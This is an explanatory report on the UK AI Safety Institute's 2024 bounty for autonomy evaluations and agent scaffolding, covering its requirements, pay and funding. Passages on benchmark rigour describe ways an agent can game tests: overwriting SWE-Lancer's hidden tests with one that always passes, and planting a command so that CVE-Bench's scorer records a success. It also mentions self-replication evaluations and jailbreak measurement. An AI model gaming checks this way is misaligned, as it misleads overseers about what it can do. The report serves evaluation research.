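# The UK AI Safety Institute's 2024 bounty for new AI evaluations and agent scaffolding

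## What was the bounty, and why did a government institute want outsiders to build its tests?

In November 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched a bounty programme to pay outsiders for new tests of what AI systems can do without human help and for software that makes those systems perform better in tests. Applicants first sent in a written design or proposal, and those whose ideas AISI accepted went on to build them. AISI posted the announcement on 5 November, according to the dated list of posts on its website, and its staff took questions from would-be applicants the following evening.

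The Institute was then a year old. Rishi Sunak's government launched it at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and placed it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set its mission as keeping fast, unforeseen progress in AI from surprising Britain and the wider world. It does this by testing new models before and after companies release them. AISI is not a regulator, does not certify any model as safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions. It relies on developers to grant early access voluntarily. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, Parliament heard in July 2026 that AISI gets the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and Britain had still not made such testing compulsory.

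On 14 February 2025, during the bounty's second stage, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the new name reflects a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and that the Institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the Institute's work would not change.

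### Evaluations, agents and scaffolds

An evaluation is a test of a specific ability of an AI system. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues), AISI's rules for outside submissions, lists its parts as instructions, input data, scoring functions and variants of the task. AISI keeps a collection of evaluations, which it calls an evaluation suite, to run on new models. It writes them in Inspect, a software framework it built for its own use and released as open source in May 2024. An evaluation in *Inspect* has three main components: a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

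Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can do simple bookkeeping. The dataset contains an instruction to read twelve files of a shop's daily takings and write the name of the best month in a new file, along with the twelve files and the correct answer, August. The solver turns the instruction into a result. It can be a single call to the model, but a model that only returns text cannot open files, so this task needs an agent, which is a model that works in many steps and uses tools such as a command line. The scorer compares the contents of the new file with "August" and records a pass or a fail.

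Agent scaffolding is the set of prompts, tools and error handling around the model that lets it work this way. Say the ninth file writes its dates in an odd format and the model's first script crashes on it. A crude scaffold ends the attempt there and the model fails, but a better one sends back the error message so that the same model can correct its script and pass. A badly written scorer can also understate what a model can do, for instance by failing it for writing "august" without the capital. Black and colleagues warn test-builders that an overly strict answer format can make a model look weaker than it is.

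Elicitation means trying to remove obstacles like these and get a model's best performance, through better prompts, a better scaffold or extra training. A test with little elicitation measures the tester's setup as much as the model.

### What AISI could test in 2024

*Our First Year*, by AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reports that AISI evaluated 16 models in its first twelve months. How much AISI could learn about each model varied a good deal by subject. The fullest public account is *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, a May 2024 report on five publicly available language models, which AISI identified only by the names of colours.

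AISI asked the models more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions written by experts, and most models answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. It tested their cyber security skills with 105 puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden string of text. The best models solved more than half of the puzzles aimed at high-school students but struggled with those for university students. AISI had written or commissioned ten of the puzzles privately to check that models were not just remembering published solutions. The models did about as well on those as on the others.

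AISI sorted its agent tasks by how long an expert software engineer would need. Short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a Linux machine, took less than an hour, while long ones, such as building a web app, could take four to twenty hours. Two of the three models tested as agents completed 20–40% of the short tasks, and the third completed under 10%. No model finished a long task, though some reached early milestones. By December 2025, AISI was reporting success rates above 40% on hour-long software tasks, up from under 5% in late 2023.

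AISI's own staff had developed only one short agent task and one long one, very few compared with the 600 private science questions. The other short tasks came from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants, and from METR, a research organisation that specialises in testing agents. The other long tasks also came from METR. This suggests that AISI relied on other people's tests most heavily for autonomy, at least in its published work.

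AISI also had reason to want better scaffolds. Its own scored 25% on GAIA, compared with 24% for one rival and 32% for the leader, though these scores are for whole systems and don't isolate the scaffold's effect. When AISI reviewed failed attempts, it found that agents often failed short tasks because of small mistakes such as syntax errors. On long tasks, they planned well at the start but then didn't test their work enough or never corrected an early mistake. Some of these failures look fixable with better error handling.

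The AI systems that needed testing were also changing. In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), also from May, its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote that agents might soon help a malicious person act in the real world, whereas chatbots had mostly supplied knowledge. Because the big developers were turning to agents, he thought agents' abilities could improve sharply, and he was unsure how capable they would be by the end of the following year.

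### What AISI asked for, and its reasons

The first track of the bounty was for evaluations. UK AISI limited it to risks from autonomous systems, one of several fields in which it tests models. It wanted tests of a model's ability to work independently on tasks that might be risky or have unintended consequences. Its only example was an AI system's ability to replicate itself across the internet, which could weaken human oversight and control. AISI had worried about self-replication from the start. The founding paper lists it among the abilities that might lead to loss of control, and UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) groups it with deceiving people and creating AI models more capable than the system itself.

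AISI did not say why it chose autonomy over other areas such as biology. One likely reason is that it had few agent tasks of its own. Secrecy may be another. The founding paper argues that only governments can run tests on national-security matters, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. Outsiders don't need such knowledge to write hard software tasks for agents, so these are easier to outsource than good tests of weapons expertise.

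The other track was for agent scaffolding. AISI offered to buy or license scaffolds that improve performance on planning, execution and coding tasks. Applicants could propose new ideas or choose from a list of existing scaffolds that AISI wanted someone to rebuild in Inspect.

Twelve days before the launch, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* had discussed the weak points of the institute's own testing, and the reasons in the call follow closely from that account. One reason concerned capability thresholds, AISI's term for specific abilities that point to potentially severe risk, can be tested for, and should trigger some action when a model shows them. AISI had only begun to identify these thresholds. It aimed to attach a set of evaluations to each and to settle in advance which results would count as crossing it.

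UK AISI argued in the call that more granular evaluations allow more accurate thresholds. The long tasks of May 2024 show the limits of coarser ones. If a model fails every task that would take a person four hours or more, the tester learns that the model is below the threshold, but not how far below. If the tester breaks the same task into steps and scores each one, they can see which abilities the model already has and which one is holding it back, and track how the gap narrows from one model to the next. Deciding where to set the threshold also requires working out which abilities actually lead to harm, and how. AISI calls this risk modelling, and in October it described the work as difficult and still in progress.

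AISI also wanted a broader set of tests. If no test covers an ability, a dangerous model can pass unnoticed, and results in one area can be a poor guide to another. In AISI's cyber tests, performance had differed so much between domains that it warned against treating a low score in one as reassurance about the others. AISI wrote that a more comprehensive suite gives "assurance that we are covering all possible risks when testing a model". No suite can cover all possible risks, however, and AISI had said in February that its evaluations were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety.

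The case for buying scaffolds is that a weak one can hide what a model can do. If an agent completes a task, the tester knows that the model can do it, but a failure may be the fault of the model or the scaffold, and the score alone does not show which. After release, a user with more time or skill may build a better scaffold and get the result that the government's test missed. In March, METR (2024) had similarly argued in its guidelines on elicitation that tests should measure what a model can do after a plausible amount of enhancement, because the people who pose a threat may fine-tune it, prompt it differently or modify it in some other way. AISI admitted in October that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim results close to the best that a well-motivated actor could achieve.

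Later work supports the worry. In its May 2024 tests, AISI stopped agents after 300,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on short tasks and 10 million on long ones. In mid-2026, AISI showed that raising such caps changes the ability that a test measures and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. That finding concerns computing budgets, but the lesson also applies to scaffolds, since both are part of the setup around the model. Scores can also come out too high if someone tunes a scaffold on the test tasks, so AISI keeps its tuning tasks and test tasks separate.

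In the call, AISI barely explained why it wanted outsiders to build the tests and scaffolds, beyond a wish for "talented individuals and organisations". Its other writing from the period partly explains this. AISI had always worked with other organisations, and had 22 partners by February 2024. For the 2023 summit, it had worked with METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research on demonstrations of risks from agents. Its team was also small for the job, with a little over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. Ilott and Leung presented the bounty as one of several efforts to get other people to do far more safety research.

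At about the same time, the British and American institutes were using tests built by outsiders. According to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had invited proposals for agent benchmarks in November 2023, they drew on LAB-Bench, Cybench and METR's task families to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. So the bounty was new mainly because it invited anyone with a good idea to build a test to AISI's specification.

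Eight days after the launch, AISI gave contributors another option. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a public repository of evaluations to which the wider research community could add. Bounty evaluations were meant for a private repository inside AISI. The Institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent people from using them to manipulate results, and a public repository cannot offer that protection.

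METR also helped with the bounty. In the call, AISI thanked it for "guidance and help" but did not say what the help was.

### The Systemic AI Safety grants

AISI expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 per successful bounty task. These figures are easy to confuse with those of the Systemic AI Safety grants, a much larger AISI programme that was open to applicants in the same weeks. The government opened the grants on 15 October 2024, and AISI ran them with two public research funders. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* lists up to £200,000 for each of around 20 projects, £4 million for the first phase, and £8.5 million for the fund as a whole.

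The two programmes also funded different things. The grants paid for research into how society can withstand the risks of widely used AI, such as deepfakes, cyber-attacks and the sudden failure of AI systems in finance. Grant applicants had to be UK-based organisations, though they could bring in international partners. The bounty paid for a finished test or working software, and individuals could apply. AISI evidently expected people to confuse the two, because the bounty page explains how they differ.

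The government announced the grants in a press release on GOV.UK, its main website, with quotations from Kyle and Hogarth. AISI announced the bounty on its own site, and no GOV.UK announcement that names it has come to light. The grants release, published three weeks before the bounty opened, does not mention it. A figure of £200,000 or £8.5 million attached to "the AISI bounty" probably refers to the grants.

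## What did applicants have to deliver, and what would they be paid?

UK AISI said in the call that a member of its technical staff would review each applicant's design or proposal. This first stage closed on 14 December 2024, after an extension. AISI then had until 19 January 2025 to send feedback and tell applicants whether they could go on to Stage 2, though early applicants might hear sooner.

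For the building work in Stage 2, AISI planned to agree a timetable with each applicant and give feedback along the way. The final deadline was 15 March, but AISI hoped to have most of the work by 15 February. An applicant approved at the very end of the feedback period therefore had just under eight weeks before the final deadline, or just under four to meet the February date.

On request, AISI would also match applicants who wanted to work on similar ideas. It held two one-hour question sessions, on 6 and 11 November, about its methods, its areas of interest and Inspect, and put the recordings online. The call listed published evaluations as examples of good work, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. AISI warned that these examples did not always match the risks it had in mind.

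One newcomer still found it hard to work out what AISI wanted. In *Getting started with model evaluations*, a December 2024 blog post, a student on an AI safety course describes finding the bounty two days before the deadline, with little experience of Inspect. The student got the software running easily, then searched through other organisations' guides before noticing on the bounty page that Stage 1 required only a design, which meant finding "a good evaluation idea, not the code just yet". The student first considered testing whether someone could trick a model into running unauthorised database commands, but other groups had already done a lot of work on that. By the end of the post, the student was still unsure how big an evaluation needed to be and whether a few successful prompts would be enough.

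The writer does not report applying. This is one person's rushed experience, so it is no guide to applicants in general, but it suggests that coding may have been a smaller obstacle for some beginners than knowing what a good evaluation looks like.

### What AISI required of an evaluation

The call gave only brief technical requirements for scaffolds. A finished scaffold had to be an Inspect solver, with any tools it needed, that helped a model with agent tasks. Evaluations had to meet the much more detailed standard by Black and colleagues, which separates AISI's requirements from its recommendations.

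Some requirements were mainly meant to reduce AISI's work. Developers had to write the evaluation in Inspect, follow the layout of AISI's template repository and pass its automated code checks. They also had to supply maintenance notes, because AISI would maintain the evaluation after accepting it.

Each submission also had to include a canary string, a long, unique code that AISI can search for to detect whether the material has got into a model's training data. A model trained on a test may have memorised the answers, in which case its score will overstate its ability. The string can't prevent a leak, and it won't reveal one if somebody copies the tasks without the file that contains it.

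Scoring had to be fully automatic. This removes the inconsistency that arises when different people mark similar attempts, and it saves time. In its October 2024 account of its methods, UK AISI described a first tier of automated tests that it could complete within a few days, often as a model's release approached. Marking every attempt by hand would slow this down.

A faulty automatic scorer makes the same mistake every time, so Black and colleagues required unit tests for any custom scorer or tool. A unit test runs a piece of code on an input for which the developer knows the correct result, and checks that the code produces it.

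*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which has four co-authors from AISI, describes a scoring error that inflated measured performance on CVE-Bench by 32.5 percentage points. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is correct, then measures the delay. The scorer looked for the pause command in the database's log. But the command could appear in the log without having run, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in its request. A unit test that gave the scorer a fake attack of this kind could have caught the error.

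Black and colleagues also wanted proof that the task was possible. The developer had to include a log showing a human or a frontier model completing at least one sample of the evaluation, or one from each category if there were several. Without this check, AISI might mistake zeros for a lack of ability when a missing file or broken tool had made the task impossible.

One success is fairly weak proof, because if a category has 50 variants, the other 49 could still be broken. Zhu and colleagues recommend a more demanding check, in which an automatic solver shows that the task works by carrying out a correct solution. A developer could run the solver on every variant.

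Even a task that can be completed may produce misleading failures, so developers also had to run a frontier model on the evaluation and check the logs for faults that might hold the model back. AISI later found a serious case of this in its own cyber security tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025) covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 tasks. One model refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts, often by typing its refusal into the tool meant for submitting answers. The scorer recorded these attempts as failures, although they didn't show whether the model could do the tasks.

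The last main requirement was that an evaluation could not encourage an agent to do anything unsafe, illegal or unethical in the real world. A test of self-replication, which AISI gave as an example of a risk, therefore could not let a model try to spread across the internet. A developer could instead simulate the outside services, or test a harmless part of the process, such as setting up software on a new machine. Either approach would give indirect evidence, and AISI had written in October that such substitutes need careful validation.

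### What AISI recommended

Black and colleagues advised developers to make the main score pass or fail, with extra scores for more detail. They also suggested splitting long tasks into subtasks, which give the granular results AISI wanted for its thresholds. They recommended keeping one version that runs from start to finish, to test whether a model can do the whole task.

Partial results are most useful on hard tests, and AISI wanted tests that would challenge current models but be possible in theory. It also wanted some confidence that models would not saturate the tests within 12 to 24 months, meaning score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. This was an ambitious target, since performance in some areas doubles every eight months, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. At that rate, performance almost triples in a year and grows eightfold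 in two.

The difficulty target also makes it harder to supply a completed sample. If no current model can pass any part of a test, a human has to do a sample instead, which could take up much of the developer's time on a long task. One way to avoid this is to include variants at several levels of difficulty, which Black and colleagues call ideal. A model can complete an easy variant to show that the setup works, and the hard ones can still be used to test later models.

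The advice was to use AI models as graders only to check whether an answer's content matches a known correct answer. Black and colleagues discouraged asking a model to rate work with a number, because such ratings have known problems with accuracy and bias. Even simple matching can go wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that in WebArena, a test of agents on websites, the model grader accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". This error and a fault in the text matching together raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. AISI checks its own model graders against scores from human experts. In July 2025, after the bounty's final deadline, it announced a statistical framework for assessing such graders, which appears among the posts in its *Science of Evaluations*.

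Developers were also meant to ask an expert how they would do the task. Experts often have their own tools and shortcuts, and a developer who doesn't know about them can badly misjudge how hard the task is. For example, a specialist might solve a problem in ten minutes with a program that the developer has never heard of and so leaves out of the test environment. An agent might then fail because it lacks a tool it would have in real life. For similar reasons, Black and colleagues recommended building a custom solver where Inspect's basic agent would limit the model's performance.

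A model's score should also stay the same over time. A live website may change and break a task that depends on it, so developers should use a fixed copy or a simulation where they can. Zhu and colleagues measured this problem in OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer. Changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section, and one agent's score there came out 28 percentage points too low.

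Most of these rules guard against scores that are too low, which fits AISI's worry about missing a dangerous ability, but scores can also be too high. In τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, some airline tasks involve a request the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent passes if the booking records don't change. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, a test of paid software work, an agent could replace the hidden tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work.

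Black and colleagues did not tell developers to make sure the agent couldn't access the answers, or to check what an agent would score by doing nothing. AISI's review might have caught problems of this kind. Once the automated checks passed, the developer invited someone from AISI to inspect the code, and AISI added the evaluation to its private collection only after approving it.

### Pay, and who took the risk

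Evaluation applicants who reached Stage 2 would get £2,000 for computing costs. Running a frontier model through long agent tasks can be expensive, and developers had to do it at least once to check their logs. AISI offered no such funding to scaffold builders in the call.

AISI would make the main payment after it received a finished evaluation that met its criteria. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, with more for exceptionally good work that took a lot of effort. The amount within that range would depend on the development time required and how well the work met the judging criteria.

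At £100 to £200 an hour, a 50-hour task would earn £5,000 to £10,000, on top of the £2,000 for computing. AISI did not say how long it expected a task to take, but this can be roughly estimated from the pay. At £100 an hour, £3,000 pays for 30 hours, and at £200 an hour, £15,000 pays for 75, though it would also pay for 150 hours at the lower rate. Someone who heard on 19 January and wanted to finish a 75-hour task by 15 February would have to work about 19 hours a week, which is a lot to fit around a full-time job.

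"Development time required" could also mean AISI's estimate of how long the task should take, rather than the hours a developer worked. If so, a beginner who spent 90 hours on a 50-hour task would earn less per hour than the advertised rate.

Applicants carried most of the risk of rejection. They wrote their Stage 1 designs unpaid, and AISI did not promise to pay for their labour if it rejected the finished evaluation. Someone who had spent 50 hours on a rejected evaluation would have gone unpaid for work worth £5,000 to £10,000 at AISI's rates of £100 to £200 an hour. A developer who thought AISI was as likely to reject the work as accept it could expect £50 to £100 an hour on average. Scaffold builders risked more, because they might also have to cover their computing costs.

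AISI reduced this risk somewhat. The first stage let it reject weak ideas before anyone had built them, and feedback during the second let developers fix problems before the final decision. AISI also said it would try to tell successful Stage 1 applicants as early as possible how likely they were to be paid. None of this guaranteed payment, and AISI did not mention partial payment for work that fell short.

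The call left several other terms to linked documents, which covered the judging criteria, intellectual property, details of the payout and the existing scaffolds that AISI most wanted in Inspect. No public copies of these documents have been found. The newcomer mentions in the blog post that the judging criteria included ideas for evaluations and an explanation of how AISI would judge the code, but gives no details of either. It is therefore unclear who would own an accepted evaluation, or whether its developer could publish it or use it elsewhere.

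The price of a scaffold is also unknown. The published rates are for a "successful task", which fits an evaluation better than a scaffold, and AISI did not say in the call whether they applied to both. Selling a scaffold to AISI could also be a very different deal from licensing it, since a seller usually gives up ownership and a licensor keeps it.

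## How much money was behind it, and what came of it?

AISI did not state the bounty's total budget in the call. The best clue is a contract titled "AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, awarded it to a company named Smarter Society on 21 October 2024, 15 days before the bounty opened. The contract was worth £2.3 million and ran to 31 March 2025. DSIT (2025) published the award notice on 9 October 2025, after the contract had ended, so applicants couldn't have learned the size of the fund from it.

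In the notice, DSIT said AISI's research unit needed outside evaluations of frontier models' dangerous capabilities to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". It added that AISI also studies whether models refuse harmful requests and ways of getting round those refusals, known as jailbreaks. Smarter Society's job was to administer "this evaluation fund". DSIT did not mention the bounty or scaffolds, or say how much of the money would go to developers and how much to Smarter Society as its fee.

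### Was this the bounty's budget?

The contract was probably for the bounty, at least in part, though this is an inference from their matching purposes and dates. AISI launched the bounty to broaden its evaluation suite with outsiders' work, and it also described the tests it wanted as dangerous capabilities evaluations. The contract began two weeks before the launch and ended 16 days after the deadline for finished work.

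Smarter Society's business also fits the bounty. The company describes itself in its directory entry, Enterprise League's *Smarter Society*, as a grant administrator for government and charities that handles schemes from design to payment. A bounty that offered small sums to many people, first for computing and later for finished work, would have needed that help. The Systemic AI Safety grants, which opened six days before the contract began, are the obvious alternative but a less likely one, because AISI already had help running them and they would not have added many tests to the suite.

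Most of the £2.3 million was probably for developers. Smarter Society (called Gemteq until September 2023) filed micro-company accounts, a simplified format for very small businesses, for the period to June 2023, according to Companies House, the official register. It would be very strange for DSIT to pay such a company close to £2.3 million just for five months of administration.

The developers' money may not all have been for the bounty. AISI limited the bounty's evaluations to autonomous systems, while DSIT described the fund as covering dangerous capabilities in general and also mentioned refusals and jailbreaks. AISI could have used some of the fund to buy cyber or biology tests outside the bounty. The notice also gives a value range of £0 to £5.3 million, so DSIT may have left room for a larger fund than it ended up with.

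The contract ended on 31 March, the last day of the government's financial year, which often limits when a department can spend its money. If a developer submitted an evaluation on 15 March, AISI had only 16 days to judge it and have Smarter Society pay. This may be why AISI hoped to have most of the work by 15 February.

The specification DSIT gave bidders or the contract itself would probably settle the question, but neither has turned up in public. DSIT also publishes monthly lists of its payments over £25,000, and neither the January nor the March 2025 list includes a payment to Smarter Society. This is weak evidence, because the contract spanned parts of six calendar months and DSIT may have paid in one of the others or after the contract ended. A payment in another month would show that DSIT spent the money, but probably not what it bought. If DSIT paid bounty winners directly, most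 of them would not appear in the lists, since even the top indicative award plus the computing money comes to £17,000.

### What £2.3 million could buy

If AISI had spent the whole sum on evaluations, it could have bought about 135 at £17,000 each, or 460 at £5,000 each, which is the lowest indicative award plus computing. Both figures are upper limits, not counts of the evaluations AISI actually bought.

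AISI would also have paid for computing on evaluations it later rejected, which would reduce the number the fund could cover. If it rejected half, each accepted evaluation would cost £19,000 at the top of the range or £7,000 at the bottom, and the fund would cover about 121 or 328. If Smarter Society also kept 10% (its real fee is unknown), those numbers would fall to about 109 and 296. Any money for scaffolds, and the higher payments AISI offered for exceptional work, would reduce them further.

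Even the lower of these figures would have been a huge increase on the two home-made agent tasks in AISI's May 2024 report. (The comparison is rough, because one evaluation can contain several tasks.)

It is doubtful whether AISI could have spent the money that fast. At the advertised hourly rates, 135 evaluations at £15,000 each would take roughly 10,000 to 20,000 hours. Finishing them in the eight weeks between the last feedback date and the final deadline would have required the equivalent of 32 to 63 full-time developers. This is possible for an open call, especially as some applicants could start earlier, but it would take many skilled people at short notice.

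Staff time may have limited the bounty more than money did. If AISI spent two working days on reviews and feedback for each accepted evaluation, 135 evaluations would have taken one person more than a year, and 460 would have taken about four years. Reviewing rejected designs would have taken more time, and AISI's small technical team also had models to test.

### Applications, awards and adopted work

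AISI moved the Stage 1 deadline from 30 November to 14 December 2024, citing "higher-than-expected interest". This is the only public sign of how many people applied, and AISI gave no figures for the interest it received or expected.

"Interest" could mean applications, but also questions, attendance at the two online sessions or requests for more time. Even a large number of applications would be weak evidence of how many evaluations AISI eventually got, because writing a design takes far less work than building a test to AISI's standard.

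AISI's later publications don't report what came of the bounty. Ilott and Leung mentioned the bounty in their review of AISI's first year, but they wrote the review in November 2024, while applications were still open. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's next director, Beaumont (2025), reported no results from it. Beaumont wrote that the funding programmes AISI launched or expanded that year had attracted "thousands of proposals", but that figure covers several programmes, so it can't be used to estimate the number of bounty applicants.

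Beaumont also listed a new AISI benchmark for early signs of self-replication among the year's achievements, but did not credit the bounty or outside developers with it. The benchmark could be connected to the bounty, since AISI had used self-replication as its example in the call. But AISI had long been interested in the subject, so its staff also had plenty of reason to build a benchmark themselves.

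No participant is known to have received an award, and no known paper credits the bounty. Someone may well have mentioned an award in a forum post or on a CV without attracting notice.

There is no public figure for how many people applied, how many reached Stage 2 or how much AISI paid them. It is also unknown whether AISI bought or licensed any scaffolds, or ran a bounty evaluation on a new model.

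Some of this silence is to be expected, because AISI keeps its tests private and could be using a bounty evaluation regularly without any public trace. The intellectual property terms may also have stopped developers from publishing their work.

Confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold totals, though, because AISI could publish the number of applications and awards without revealing anything about the tests. It has released totals for other programmes. It announced 20 Systemic AI Safety grants, according to Granted AI's *UK AISI awards 20 systemic AI safety grants*. The AI Security Institute also reports that the first round of the Alignment Project, a later fund it supports along with other governments, companies and philanthropists, totalled over £27 million for more than 60 projects.

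Those programmes pay for research, so they benefit more from publicity than a scheme for buying private tests would. Still, if the bounty had brought in a hundred good evaluations, AISI would probably have mentioned it somewhere by now. Its silence is mild evidence against a very large success, but is little help in distinguishing a modest success from a failure.

### What AISI funded next

AISI was already buying tests directly from companies while the bounty was running. For example, it had a £440,000 contract with the AI security company Gray Swan, according to Stotles' *AISI DSIT offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement*, a procurement website's copy of the official notice. Gray Swan was to build private hacking exercises, some simulating a whole attack, and a benchmark of how easily attackers can get past AI agents' safeguards.

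At the end of March 2025, DSIT paid Gray Swan a total of £702,730 from AISI's budget. That is more than the contract was worth, so some of the money was probably for other work. DSIT also paid £260,100 to Pattern Labs, another AI security company. It recorded all the payments as consultancy, so it is unclear how much was spent on evaluations.

AISI also launched a £5 million Challenge Fund that month. *UK Launches £5M AI Security Challenge Fund to Tackle Critical Risks* (Werner, 2025) reported the launch on 24 March, nine days after the bounty's final deadline, and gave the maximum grant as £200,000. The fund could cover 25 projects at that size. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists research institutions and non-profit organisations in any country as eligible, so the fund, unlike the bounty, was not aimed at individuals.

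The fund also differed in subject, since most of its work concerns ways to make AI safer, whereas the bounty paid for ways to measure what AI can do. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund* lists four priorities: safeguards against misuse, protocols for keeping AI under control, alignment of AI's goals with human intentions, and the resilience of systems and infrastructure. Some of this work might produce new tests, particularly the evaluation of control protocols.

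DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) announced the closest thing to a successor to the bounty, a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, part of a non-profit research organisation. The two sides concluded it on 1 July, after 18 organisations had bid. Like the bounty, the contract covers autonomous capabilities, but it adds cyber capabilities and pays for research as well as evaluations. DSIT had first estimated its value at £2.5 million and did not explain why the final figure was twice that. When DSIT compared the bids, quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%.

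A standing partner can do things that are hard to arrange through a bounty. Suppose a new model solves every variant of a test within a month of AISI adopting it. A partner that is still under contract can make harder variants, while a bounty developer has already taken the payment and may have moved on to another job. AISI can also give a partner sensitive information that it would not put in a public call, and ask it to work out which abilities actually lead to harm before anyone builds a test. The main cost is that AISI relies heavily on one organisation's staff and ideas. It may also end up paying for work that doesn't succeed, a risk that it had mostly left to the developers in the bounty. (DSIT did not publish the payment terms, so it is unclear how much of that risk Rethink Priorities carries.)

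Grants move even more of the risk to the funder. A researcher can do good work for a year and find that a method fails, which is still a useful result. Grant recipients also usually publish their findings so others can build on them, which isn't possible when bounty evaluations are kept private.

The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that AISI gave up on the bounty and turned to something better. The Challenge Fund opened so soon after the bounty's final deadline that AISI must have planned it before it could judge all the finished evaluations. The payments to Gray Swan and Pattern Labs fell in the same month as that deadline, so AISI was using several methods at once. Only the Rethink Priorities contract came late enough to reflect lessons from the finished work, and even then DSIT first needed time to run a competition with 18 bidders.

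A successful bounty could also have led to that contract. If AISI had received dozens of new evaluations, it would have needed people to run them, fix them and replace the ones that became too easy, and its own staff were already busy.

AISI does not appear to have run a second round. This counts slightly against the bounty, since AISI would have had good reason to repeat it if it had been very pleased with the first. But the fund's contract, if that contract was for the bounty, ended with the financial year. AISI may have had no money set aside for another round, or no staff free to review one.

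## Does paying outsiders for evaluations work?

AISI published no results from its bounty, so the best evidence on whether such schemes work comes from other programmes. A forecast also exists from before the bounty. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, written in the first half of 2023, is about schemes that pay members of the public for getting an AI system to do something dangerous. AISI paid people to build the tests instead, but many of the same arguments apply. (Rethink Priorities UK later won AISI's £5 million research contract.)

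Rethink Priorities thought bounties were worth trying, at a cost of up to $500,000 per programme. It expected them to produce a few new insights and bring talented people into the field, perhaps even where the submissions added little. It also expected bounties to help AI safety less than they had helped cyber security, because faults in AI systems are harder to fix quickly.

The closest precedent at the time, OpenAI's 2022 contest for feedback on problems with ChatGPT, was discouraging. It drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher felt that none of the entries had told OpenAI's staff anything of much value, and mainly blamed the way OpenAI had set up the contest. AISI asked much more of each entrant, which should have meant fewer but better entries.

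### Finding people and ideas

An open call can reach people the buyer wouldn't have thought to ask. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, has published some evidence for this. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions in which Palisade let outside teams enter AI agents against humans. This is the closest published evidence on AISI's scaffolding track, since the teams were competing to get the best performance out of AI models.

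Palisade invited 14 companies, researchers and AI labs to the first competition, but only two took part. None of the nine security start-ups it invited accepted. Three of the five outside AI teams, including the one that did best, had volunteered without an invitation.

The competition ran for 48 hours in March 2025, with 20 puzzles and $7,500 in prizes. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 puzzles, and the highest-ranked of them, CAI, came 20th among the 403 registered teams.

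It is less clear that outside scaffolds made the difference. Two of the seven agents were Palisade's own, including Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to which Palisade had added little more than a suitable prompt. Claude Code also solved 19 puzzles and came 21st. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold, while another team reached 19 after 17 hours. The puzzles were too easy to show how much the extra hours had helped.

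A harder competition a week later showed a clearer difference between the agents. CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th of 8,129 teams, while Palisade's version of Claude Code solved five. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with an external machine, and Palisade hadn't designed its setup for that. The outside team's scaffold did something the in-house one couldn't, but Palisade could presumably have fixed the problem with more time, and only one outside AI team took part.

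Petrov and Volkov also cite cases in which a second team got much better results from AI models than the first. Meta reported a 5% success rate on one type of software flaw, and Google's Project Zero raised it to 100% with simple changes to the agent. On another hacking benchmark, five weeks of work raised the best reported score for GPT-4o from 40% to 92%.

Judging by its own data, AISI seems to have sought scaffolds at a good time. It found that the advantage of the best outside scaffolds over a basic one on SWE-bench peaked in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap had narrowed by late 2025. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had come to matter less or the benchmark had become too easy, but a scaffold bought through the bounty may have lost much of its advantage within a year.

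CAI won $750 in a competition, according to *CAI* (2025), which comes to $1.50 for each of its 500 development hours. That prize bought only one performance with a general security tool. AISI would probably have had to pay much more, because it wanted software that it could keep and run on new models.

### Buying finished tests

The closest comparison for the evaluation track is METR's task bounty, which was already running when AISI designed its own. METR wanted tasks that would take a skilled professional at least six hours, and some that would take more than 20. It suggested subjects including software engineering, cyber security and machine learning, and preferred tasks that an agent could do mostly by writing code.

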